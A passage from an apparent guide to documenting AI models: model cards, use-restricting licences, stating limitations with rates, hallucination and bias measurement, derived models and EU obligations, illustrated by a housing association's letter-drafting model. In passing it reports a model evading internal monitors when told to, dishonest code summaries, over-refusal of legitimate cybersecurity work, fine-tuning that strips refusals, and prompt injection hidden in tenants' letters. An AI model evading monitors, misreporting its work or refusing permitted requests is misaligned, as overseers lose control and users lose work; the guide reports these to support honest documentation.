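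Very broad terms may also become riskier for companies. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that would void problematic terms and penalise companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

The housing team can keep the licence's disclaimer of warranties and still include a use section that reports what it tested. "In our test, 78% of drafts were acceptable, and an officer must check each one" states a fact and a condition, so it seems much easier to defend than "Suitable for all housing associations", a promise the team cannot back up. Companies covered by the EU's Code of Practice or California's SB 53 have to state intended uses anyway, so they can choose only how precisely to state them.

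### Licences that restrict use

Some developers turn their exclusions into legal terms. A Responsible AI License (RAIL) lets people use and share a model but forbids certain uses, such as harassment or disinformation. Other developers publish a separate acceptable use policy.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with use-restricting licences by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and reported that 12.1% had use-restricting licences and 61.5% had open-source ones. These must be percentages of the nearly 650,000 models with a licence, since most of the 1.7 million had none. On that reading, about 79,000 models restricted use, or less than 5% of the total.

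Restrictions are more common among popular models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence. The 21.2% excludes versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which made up another 19.2% of the 500. Qwen has a usage policy, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the Qwen model cards nor their licences mention it.

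A policy like that has little legal force. Apache 2.0, which covers most of the Qwen models, grants broad rights to use and share a model and allows no extra restrictions. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website links to if users had no real notice of them. Even a licence that contains the restrictions may be hard to enforce, because it relies on copyright, and courts may decide that nobody holds copyright in model weights.

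Developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion moved from a use-restricting licence to an open-source one and back. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted use of its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers are uncertain about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

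Nobody knows how much misuse these terms prevent. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) describe frequent violations and report that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses are acceptable, partly because private terms can discourage honest research and restrict competition, though they accept that developers would then have fewer tools against misuse. Anthropic can monitor its service and close accounts, but its outside researchers still found conversations about prohibited activities. This shows that a policy does not stop all misuse, but not how much misuse there would be without one.

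For downloaded models, the evidence is even weaker. McDuff and colleagues point out that existing tools can detect restricted code in a program but are less able to detect what the program does with it. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse over time between models with strong policies and models with weak ones, but acknowledge that it would be hard to establish cause. For example, developers who write careful policies may also train their models to refuse more requests.

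The housing team could adopt a licence that forbids using the model for eviction decisions. The licence might give the team a legal claim against a landlord who ignored the ban, but the team would probably never find out unless a tenant or an officer complained. The team should therefore put a contact address next to the exclusions, whichever licence it chooses.

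## Stating known limitations

A limitation is a condition under which a model fails or becomes unreliable. The housing team has to describe such conditions even for the model's intended use, because officers who keep to that use will still get some bad drafts.

### From a warning to an entry

On the help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google warns that the apps "may provide inaccurate or inappropriate responses about people" and advises users to double-check. The same is true of every chatbot, so the warning doesn't help users decide which replies to check most carefully. Google Cloud lists limitations of its Gemini products by category, including "edge cases", unusual situations that the training data represents poorly. A customer who has not seen the training data cannot tell whether their work is an edge case.

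A useful entry gives the condition, the failure, the rate, the consequence and the remedy. Suppose the housing team rereads the seven test drafts that promised a false date. It finds that all seven were replies to tenants asking about a repair with no date set, and that 50 of the 200 letters concerned such repairs.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Condition | The tenant asks about a repair, and the case notes give no date for it. |
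| Failure | The draft promises a date anyway. |
| Rate | 7 of 50 such letters in our June 2026 test, or 14% (95% interval 7% to 26%). |
| Consequence | The tenant may miss work to wait for a visit that nobody has booked. |
| Remedy | Compare every date in the draft with the case notes before sending it. |

Reporting only the overall rate of 3.5% would have hidden this pattern. If half of another landlord's letters are about undated repairs, about 7% of its drafts might contain a false date. The 14% may be too high, though, because the team chose the condition after seeing where the failures were. The team should check the figure on new letters.

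Remedies need evidence too. Before the team recommends adding "no date set" to the case notes, it should rerun the 50 letters with that line and report the results.

### Measured, observed and suspected

Developers usually know about some failures only from a few complaints, and suspect others because of how they built the model. They can still list these, as long as they make clear how much they know about each one.

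| What the developer knows | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Measured: a test produced a rate | "The model promised a false date for 7 of 50 letters about undated repairs." |
| Observed: people have seen it, but nobody has counted | "Officers have reported four drafts that admitted fault for damp. We do not know how often this happens. Remove any admission that a manager has not approved." |
| Suspected: the way the developers built the model makes it likely | "Some training letters date from 2019, so the model may state rules that have since changed. We have not tested this. Check legal statements against current guidance." |

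"Rarely" and "sometimes" are poor substitutes for a rate, since readers will interpret them differently. "Four reports in June" is better, although the true number of bad drafts may be much higher if officers correct most of them without telling anyone.

Liang and colleagues found that 30.1% of the limitations sections in the 2022 Hugging Face cards discussed limitations of the data and 27.2% discussed limitations of the model. One developer wrote that a model "may" have the same biases as BERT, the older language model it was built on. "May" was the right word because the limitation was suspected. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 11.6% of all limitations sections, but in about 89% of those for the 100 most downloaded models.

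### Why the list is never complete

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, so developers test a sample and hope that the model behaves similarly on the rest.

Models can fail at tasks that seem easier than ones they have mastered. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual questions, such as counting the regions in a picture. Three people answered 96% correctly on average. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, answered 10.6% correctly, and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5% correctly despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Newer models have since replaced all six, but the results show that a good coding score can be a poor guide to a model's vision. The models also tended to succeed on different questions, so one model's list of limitations may not fit another.

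Testers also find failures mainly where they look for them. The housing team's grading rules did not cover admissions of liability, so the test did not measure how often these occurred. A few days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the discussion of alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

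A limitations section should record what the developers tested and what they did not. The housing team could write, "We tested letters in English from May 2026. We did not test long correspondence, letters from children or letters that describe an emergency." The section should also give an address for reporting new failures.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose the team checks 300 drafts for threats of eviction and finds none. If the true rate of such drafts is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that produces such threats in 1% of its drafts would therefore have about a 5% chance of passing the test, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

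The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* trials with no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, or 1,000 bad replies in 100,000. (The Wilson interval, which the team used for its other rates, gives a slightly higher limit, mainly because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.) To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 drafts with no failures, which would take 150 hours to read at three minutes each.

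The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose that 10% of January's letters are about broken boilers, and that the model gives dangerous advice in 30% of its replies to them. January's failure rate would be 3%, but a test on May letters, none of them about broken boilers, would miss the problem however many letters it used. Ten drafts for each of 30 letters also don't count as 300 independent trials, since the model may handle all ten versions of a letter in the same way.

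The choice of test cases can greatly change a failure rate, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows. GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content 5.2% of the time on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI also simulated ordinary use by having Sol write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations. The rate in that simulation was 0.07%, about 70 times lower. Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the hard prompts but slightly worse in the simulation.

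The simulation also indicates roughly how large a test needs to be. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 per 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. A test of 300 ordinary conversations would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one such reply. The team cannot search for failures that rare, but it can write "We found no threats of eviction in 300 drafts, so the rate in similar letters is probably below 1%" instead of "The model does not threaten tenants".

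### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A high average score can hide unreliable behaviour. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers collected six replies to every question. From these they estimated how often a model would answer correctly on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 replies right if asked each question in a group four times.

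| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 replies correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. Opus 5.5 trails the leader by 6.6 points in the middle column but by 29.4 points in the last.

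If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get a question right on all 16 tries only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

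These two patterns call for different advice. Suppose the housing team generates five drafts for each of its 200 letters, and 35 of the 1,000 drafts contain a false date. If those 35 are all five drafts for seven letters, the team should look for what the seven have in common and state it as a condition. If they come from 35 different letters, there may be no condition to state, and officers would have to check the dates in every draft.

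A model can fail under narrower conditions than its developer expects. Kelly and colleagues found that, among the 12 best models, most groups of four questions with any failure had only one question that caused trouble, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. "The model sometimes miscounts objects that overlap, and may get a very similar picture right" is therefore closer to their findings than "The model cannot count objects", which is too broad.

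People cannot reliably predict these failures from how hard a task seems to them. The models almost always solved the logical deduction tasks, where human testers were least accurate, but did worst on tasks that people found easy, such as counting objects and reading text in images. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

The exam also tested one possible remedy, longer reasoning. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of groups with 16 correct replies from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. A developer who writes "use high effort for reliable results" should therefore add that this helps little with images.

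Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the exam is harder than a random set of easy questions, and these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not chosen to target those models directly. On the original questions, 91% of people's individual answers were correct. Anyone who cites the exam in a limitations section should say how the questions were chosen.

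### Hallucination

Documentation for almost every generative model needs an entry on hallucination, but there is no single hallucination rate to report because evaluators use at least three methods, and each produces a different kind of number.

One method is to ask factual questions with known answers. Artificial Analysis does this in a test called AA-Omniscience, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. It found a hallucination rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, a model from December 2025. As VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explains, this does not mean that 91% of the model's answers were false. It means that when the model did not know the answer, it made one up 91% of the time. The same model had the highest accuracy of any tested. With invented results for 1,000 questions, the calculation works like this:

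| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 550 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 410 | 480 |
| Declined to answer | 40 | 320 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 91% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 41% | 48% |

Model A has the worse hallucination rate but gives fewer false answers. A card that reports only one of these rates should define it.

Another method is to check the claims in replies to realistic prompts. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.2 Thinking with a grading model that could search the web. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of replies contained at least one major error. Both figures can be right because a reply usually makes several claims. If each reply made seven independent claims, each with a 0.8% chance of error, about 5.5% of replies would contain a mistake. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites another figure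 from OpenAI's documentation, an average of 10.9%, which fell when the model could browse the web.

Evaluators can also compare a model's output with a record of what is true, such as source code or case notes. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 summarized code dishonestly 4.6% of the time in one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. This method is the closest to the housing team's check for false dates.

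A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another. It can change with the subject, the tools, the reasoning effort and the length of the reply. Even one developer may use different settings for different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports safety tests run at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users get, and capability tests run at the highest. A buyer who combined the best results from both would be describing performance that was not measured at any single setting.

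The housing team should report the false dates in its card and state that it has not measured other invented details, such as phone numbers. It should not copy its base model's published hallucination rate, because that rate probably comes from general knowledge questions.

### Social bias

Social bias is harder to measure because someone has to decide which differences between groups are unfair. A common test changes a detail that suggests a person's group, such as their name, and keeps everything else the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card includes a "first-person fairness" evaluation, which tests whether a chatbot treats its own users differently based on such details. Other tests compare error rates between groups or check for stereotypes in text about people.

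Different methods of measuring bias can give different results for the same model. It might write equally helpful letters to tenants with Polish and English names, yet make every nurse in its stories a woman. An average across groups can also hide a serious problem for one of them, as with the lower recall for Black children in OpenAI's image classifier.

*Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that violations of Google's safety policies increased by 5.4 percentage points in a multilingual test compared with the previous model, while the general text test improved by 0.4 points. People who write in languages other than English may therefore have lost some protection that other users kept. Google says that the failures it reviewed by hand were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, but it does not give the underlying rates or name the languages, so a Polish-speaking user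 cannot tell whether the result affects them.

The housing team could run a name test on 100 letters about damp, generating a draft for each under two names. Suppose the drafts offer an inspection in 81 cases under the first name and 74 under the second, with 12 letters getting the offer only under the first name and five only under the second. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from −1 to 15 points. The team could write, "For 100 letters about damp, drafts offered an inspection slightly more often under one name than the other. The difference could be chance, but the test was too small to rule out a gap of 15 points." It should not report this result as "We found no bias".

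That result would apply only to two names, one kind of letter and one decision. Another pair of names might suggest a different age, religion or class, and the same name can suggest different things in different countries. The result also wouldn't show whether the model would be fair if a landlord used it to rank repair requests, where a small bias could determine which tenants wait through the winter for repairs.

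### What three developers publish

Other parts of a model's documentation are often better places to find its limitations than the limitations section. In the counts below, a statement is specific if it gives a condition, a date or a comparison that a reader could check, and generic if it would fit almost any similar model. This rule is generous because it does not require a specific statement to include a rate.

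| Model and developer | Passage counted | Specific | Generic | Reference to another card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google | "Known Limitations" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google | "Known Limitations" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI | Failures and drawbacks in the six opening points | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic | Weaknesses in the summary's comments on coding misuse and alignment | 3 | 1 | 0 |

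The passages are too different for the table to rank the developers, but none of these statements includes a failure rate.

The limitations entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is three sentences long. It mentions hallucinations, occasional slowness and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and only the cutoff is specific. Two pages later, the card lists possible deterioration in long conversations as one of the model's main risks, also without a rate. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card is more useful on the cutoff, stating that the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some subjects but may stop at January 2025 in others. In a different section, that card reports an increase in multilingual safety violations.

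Some of Google's other cards don't state limitations themselves but refer readers to another card. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* to the Gemini 3 Flash card. For the robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card. Someone who wants to know when a robot might misjudge a distance therefore has to follow two references and ends up at the card for Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer card, for Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026.

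OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has no section called "Limitations", but its opening points include two: the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, and its cybersecurity safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users. The body gives many rates, including scores for avoiding overwrites of a user's own changes during a task. Sol scored 0.83 and the cheaper Luna 0.73, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could turn these scores into a full entry by adding a consequence and a remedy, such as "You may lose work. Back up your files before you start." The contents page allots at most about a page each to hallucinations and bias, and more than 30 to the assessment of dangerous capabilities.

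Anthropic compares Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and names the areas where Sonnet 5 is worse. Sonnet 5 refuses legitimate requests more often in cybersecurity-related coding tests, and it is slightly easier to mislead with harmful system prompts or with prefilled text, where someone else writes the start of the model's reply. These comparisons help customers decide whether to switch models.

The cards also differ greatly in length. The Gemini 3 Pro card has eight numbered pages, the GPT-5.6 card at least 79, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319. The 4.6% rate for dishonest code summaries is on page 155 of Anthropic's card. A short list of known limitations at the front, with page references to the evidence, would make long cards much more useful to people who won't read them in full.

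### Reasons for silence

Developers have a commercial reason to keep limitations vague. If the housing team publishes a 14% rate of false dates in one kind of letter, and a competitor writes only that its model "may contain inaccuracies", a careless buyer may prefer the competitor. High scores also attract customers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published the model's best score at any effort level. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score is "better for their marketing". They also said the system card did not always explain its evaluations properly, citing the hallucination test as an example.

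A developer's reputation can suffer even if it doesn't disclose a model's limitations. Google refused to disclose how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates, according to FeedBagel's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*. But outsiders can run their own tests, as Artificial Analysis had done with Gemini 3 Flash, and the press can then report a figure without the developer's explanation. Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' limitations, as Fortune (2025) reported. Buyers should treat a missing rate as unknown, since its absence doesn't show that the rate is low.

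The risk of misuse is a better reason for withholding some details. A prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards is useful to attackers and of little use to most customers. But few ordinary limitations carry this risk. Nobody can do much harm by knowing that a model invents repair dates or miscounts overlapping keys, and users who don't know may be harmed.

A limitation is difficult to state publicly when an attacker could exploit it just by knowing when it occurs. If a model's safeguards are weak in one language, naming that language would help people who want to misuse the model as well as the businesses that need to protect their users. The developer could tell those businesses privately, fix the weakness, and then name the language publicly. If it cannot fix the weakness soon, it should at least publish how often the safeguards fail and a remedy, such as adding a separate filter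 for languages other than English.

In most cases, developers can describe a weakness without publishing the method for exploiting it. OpenAI's Astra card reports that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to, which matters to anyone who relies on such monitoring. The housing team can likewise warn officers that a tenant might attempt prompt injection by hiding instructions in a letter. It can ask them to question any unexpected promise in a draft, without publishing the wording that worked best in its tests.

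## Documenting derived models and new versions

The housing team's model gets much of its ability, and many of its failures, from a base model that someone else built. The same is true of any derived model, meaning one made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise changing an existing model. Its developers have to decide which parts of the base model's documentation still apply, and some of the developers Tang and colleagues interviewed were unsure who should document what.

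### What carries over from the base model

A derived model shares its base model's training history. If the developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens of data with a June 2025 cutoff, the derived model's card can repeat those facts and link to the base model's card. But modifying a model changes the parameters that produce its behaviour, so claims about the base model's behaviour may not be true of the derived model. Scores and failure rates therefore need new tests.

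Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 gigabytes at 16 bits.

| | Training data | Evaluation | Intended use | Limitations |
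|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Link to the base model's entry and add the new data | Test both models in the same way | Rewrite for the new task, within the base model's licence | Retest the base model's known failures and its refusals of harmful requests |
| Distillation | Name the teacher, its version and the prompts, and add any earlier training of the student | Test the student, because the teacher's scores do not apply | Rewrite, and check the teacher's terms on reusing its output | Look for the teacher's errors as well as new ones |
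| Merging | Link to the entries for every parent | Test the merged model, because no parent's scores apply | List only uses tested after the merge, and follow every parent's licence | Retest each parent's known failures and look for new ones |
| Quantisation | Keep the entry, and add any text used to calibrate the compression | Rerun the main tests and report the difference | Keep the same uses if the results hold up | Keep the list, and retest the most serious failures |

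Developers who fine-tune a model need to retest its refusals, because several research groups have shown since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken them. A few harmful examples can be enough, and harmless training data sometimes has the same effect. In other experiments, training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The size of the effect varies with the model and the data, so a developer cannot predict it from the base model's card.

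Quantisation usually changes behaviour less. Suppose the housing team quantises its model to run on a landlord's older computer, and the number of acceptable drafts in a 200-letter test falls from 156 to 150. If 14 letters got an acceptable draft only from the original model and eight only from the quantised one, the loss is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 7.6. The team could write, "We found no clear loss of quality, but our test could not rule out a loss of about 8 percentage points."

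Testing a model cannot establish the full list of its data sources, the terms on which the developer obtained them, or how much of the text came from another model. Unless the original developer publishes this information, people who receive the weights will not have it, and it will also be missing for every model derived from those weights. If one of three merged models is undocumented, the merged model's training data is partly unknown.

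### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. They identified each model's parent from the tags on its page, so a derived model without a tag appears to have no parent. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models across five generations. IBM's base model has 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

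Someone who downloads a fifth-generation model may have to read five model cards to learn its history. Most downloads involve shorter chains. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models at least two derivations away from the original.

Laufer and colleagues found that when a derived model and its parent both have cards, the parent's is about twice as long on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models have a card with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card is not necessarily bad, since it can link to the parent's card instead of repeating it. Laufer and colleagues did not check whether the shorter cards linked to the parent or reported new tests.

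Derived models also have fewer language tags than their parents, and the tags shift towards English. These tags are weak evidence of ability. If the "Polish" tag is dropped from a model fine-tuned on English letters, the model may still write good Polish, or it may have become much worse at it.

### Licence terms that disappear

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 parent–child links between models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive terms or towards copyleft terms, which require people to share adaptations on the same terms. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, which forbids certain uses. When a Gemma descendant has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those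 restrictions.

Developers drop more licence terms when they build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of popular models with those of the GitHub projects whose code runs them. They judged that in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project broke the model's terms. AI-specific licences often forbid particular uses, but only 0.4% of projects using a model with such a licence kept this type of licence.

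The 35.5% rate depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues treated those AI-specific licences. When they checked the same links against the rules in an EU licensing tool, which lacks such licences, the rate was 3.2%. They assume that an application must include the model's original terms. That seems right for a project that distributes a copy of the model, but more debatable for one whose code only downloads it from Hugging Face to the user's computer.

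Developers could have fixed 86.4% of the licence conflicts by choosing a compatible licence for the application. Other conflicts originate in the model or its training data. If the training data's licence forbids commercial use, giving the model a different licence does not remove the restriction, so an application developer who wants to charge money needs a different model.

In their 2026 follow-up, Jewitt and colleagues traced chains from datasets to applications and found that permissive licence terms survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time, while each restrictive type survived less than 7% of the time. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the model's use restrictions. A documenter can help by copying into the card itself the conditions that recipients must pass on, because many people evidently read only the licence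 label.

### When a modifier has duties in the EU

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is the computing power used for the modification, with a threshold of one third of what the original developer used for training.

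Few of those who modify a model come close to the threshold. The housing team's base model took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train, so the threshold is about 2.4 × 10^23. Fine-tuning it on 44 million tokens took about 2 × 10^18 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The team would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

If modifiers do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, their threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 operations and as a systemic risk at 10^25, so most models in each class used more. A developer who keeps a base model's training compute secret can therefore lower the threshold for everyone who modifies the model.

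Modifiers who become providers have to document only the modification, unless the base model has systemic risk. In that case, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties to assess and reduce that risk.

Computing power is a convenient test, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Someone could remove most of a model's refusals with a few hundred examples and stay far below the threshold. The European Commission calls the threshold indicative, and its FAQ adds that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the original provider anything, and recommends that providers require disclosure by contract.

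### When the base model has no training summary

A modifier above the threshold likewise has to summarise only the new training data. In the form's "model dependencies" field, the modifier names the base model and links to its summary "where available". If there is no such summary, readers learn only about the data used for the modification. Modifiers below the threshold do not have to publish a summary.

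Blankvoort and colleagues took Hugging Face's SmolLM3 for a modified version of an earlier model that had no summary. They were unsure what the law required in that case, so they deducted no points. The AI Accountability Lab's *SmolLM3-3B* page also classes the model as fine-tuned. But in the summary, Hugging Face lists the model's dependencies as "None" and describes 11 trillion tokens of data, including the pre-training data. SmolLM3 was therefore probably trained from scratch, and its summary covers all its training data. If two groups of specialists could misread one of the better summaries on such a basic point, rights holders will probably struggle too.

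Hugging Face used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to generate some of SmolLM3's training text but does not link to a summary of either model's training data, which leaves a gap in SmolLM3's documentation. The AI Accountability Lab lists no Qwen summary. Qwen3 came out before August 2025, so its summary is not due until August 2027.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS and IBM's Granite 4.1 are clearer examples of missing base summaries. Anyone can download and modify both models, but the lab found no summary for either. A company that extensively retrained one of them could fill in its own form correctly and still have no base summary to link to. It should at least write, "We looked for the base model's summary on 1 December 2026 and did not find one."

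### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that current model cards do not meet the needs of people downstream of open-weight models. They object to warnings such as "may generate harmful content" that do not describe how the model was tested. They also describe a "hidden heritage problem", in which nobody can tell whether a model's refusals or values came from its developer or from another model that supplied its training data.

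Their evidence comes from the same 500 popular models in which they counted usage policies. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had fields on safety. The paper's keyword counts are less reliable. It reports that the cards of 256 models mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but the keywords for that category include "capabilit*", so a card that mentions "coding capabilities" would count. The survey therefore probably overstates how much the cards contain about safety, which strengthens their case.

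They propose combining a usage policy and a revised licence with a new "safety card". The card would record the base model, any teacher models, how the developers trained the model to refuse requests, and how it responded to harmful requests in several forms, such as role-play. A notice for derived models would tell fine-tuners to replace the old safety results with their own.

Chae and colleagues anticipate the objection that disclosure duties are burdensome and often useless, which critics also raise against privacy notices. They reply that model cards have technically capable readers. This may answer the objection about usefulness, but it doesn't address the burden on writers, many of whom are individuals or very small teams. The template has nine sections, and only the benchmarks section is optional.

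The housing team could complete the heritage section in less than an hour, because it already knows its base model's version and which model wrote the synthetic letters. The behaviour section would take much more work. Testing 40 harmful requests in each of five forms on both its own model and the base model would produce 400 replies, which would take nearly seven hours to read at a minute each. Even if the team's model refused all 40 requests in one form, its true failure rate for that form could still be about 7%, so the test would detect a collapse in refusals but not a modest decline. The template also covers medical advice, self-harm, child safety, bias and other topics.

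Many of the answers are tick boxes, which save time but lose information. A developer could tick "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions" whether the model refuses 95% of them or all of them.

Small developers should adopt the heritage section and the notice for derived models, which take little work and contain facts that nobody further down the chain can recover. The behaviour tests should depend on the model's use. A model whose drafts an officer reads before sending them needs fewer tests than a public chatbot for teenagers. Hosting sites could reduce the work by automatically copying heritage details from a parent model's card to those of its derived models, an idea that Chae and colleagues leave for future research. Software already writes part of many derived models' cards, so it could presumably fill in these fields too.

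### When a model changes under the same name

Online services often offer a general model name that points to the newest version and dated names for fixed versions. If a buyer tests a model under its general name in June and the developer replaces it in August, the buyer's results describe a model they no longer use. Behaviour can also change while the parameters stay the same, if the developer alters the hidden instructions, a filter, a search tool or the default reasoning effort. The developer of an open-weight model can also replace a file without renaming it, but users who saved the old file's hash can detect the change.

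Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that under the EU guidelines, a model remains the same model when its original provider trains it further, however much computing power the provider uses. The provider must keep the documentation up to date. The European Commission lets one training summary cover several versions if its content would be identical for each. Otherwise, a new version's summary can cover only the added data and link to the original summary, so readers may need both.

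A version record tells readers which results still apply. The housing team's entry, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Item | Tenant Letters 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Version and date | In use from 2 November 2026. Replaces version 1.0. |
| What changed | Our software now adds "No date set" to the case notes when nobody has booked a repair. The model file and its hash are the same. |
| Reason | Version 1.0 sometimes promised false repair dates. |
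| Tests repeated | We used 50 new letters about undated repairs. Version 1.0 promised a false date in six drafts and version 1.1 in one, or 2% (95% interval 0.4% to 10.5%). |
| Results carried over | The figure of 78% acceptable drafts comes from version 1.0. We have not repeated that test. |
| What got worse | Officers have reported two drafts that told tenants no repair was planned when one was. We do not know how often this happens. |
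| Earlier version | We have kept version 1.0 and its card, and will send them on request. |

The "Results carried over" row is the easiest to forget, but without it readers would assume that the 78% describes version 1.1. If an online service publishes no such record, its customers can rerun a fixed set of test prompts every month.

### What the housing team can say about its base model

A derived model's model card should distinguish the facts about the base model that the team checked itself from those it knows only from the developer.

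| Basis | What the team can write |
|---|---|
| Our own checks | "We started from the 8-billion-parameter model named above and have published the hash of the file we downloaded. In our test, 64% of its drafts were acceptable." |
| The developer's word | "The developer gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2025 and an Apache 2.0 licence. We have not tested the cutoff or checked the terms of the training data." |
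| Not known to us | "The developer has not published its data sources. We cannot say whether they include tenants' personal data, pirated books or text from other models." |

The team cannot write that its model is free of copyrighted material or personal data, even if it checked all of its own letters. It also cannot present the base model's safety scores as its own, but it could write, "The developer reports these scores for the base model. We have not repeated the tests since fine-tuning."

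If the base model reached the EU market after 2 August 2025, its developer has to publish a training summary, even under an open licence. The team should request this summary and record the date and the reply, because another landlord that fine-tunes Tenant Letters will start from this card and may have no other way of learning what the base model was trained on.

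## Checking the finished document, including machine-written drafts

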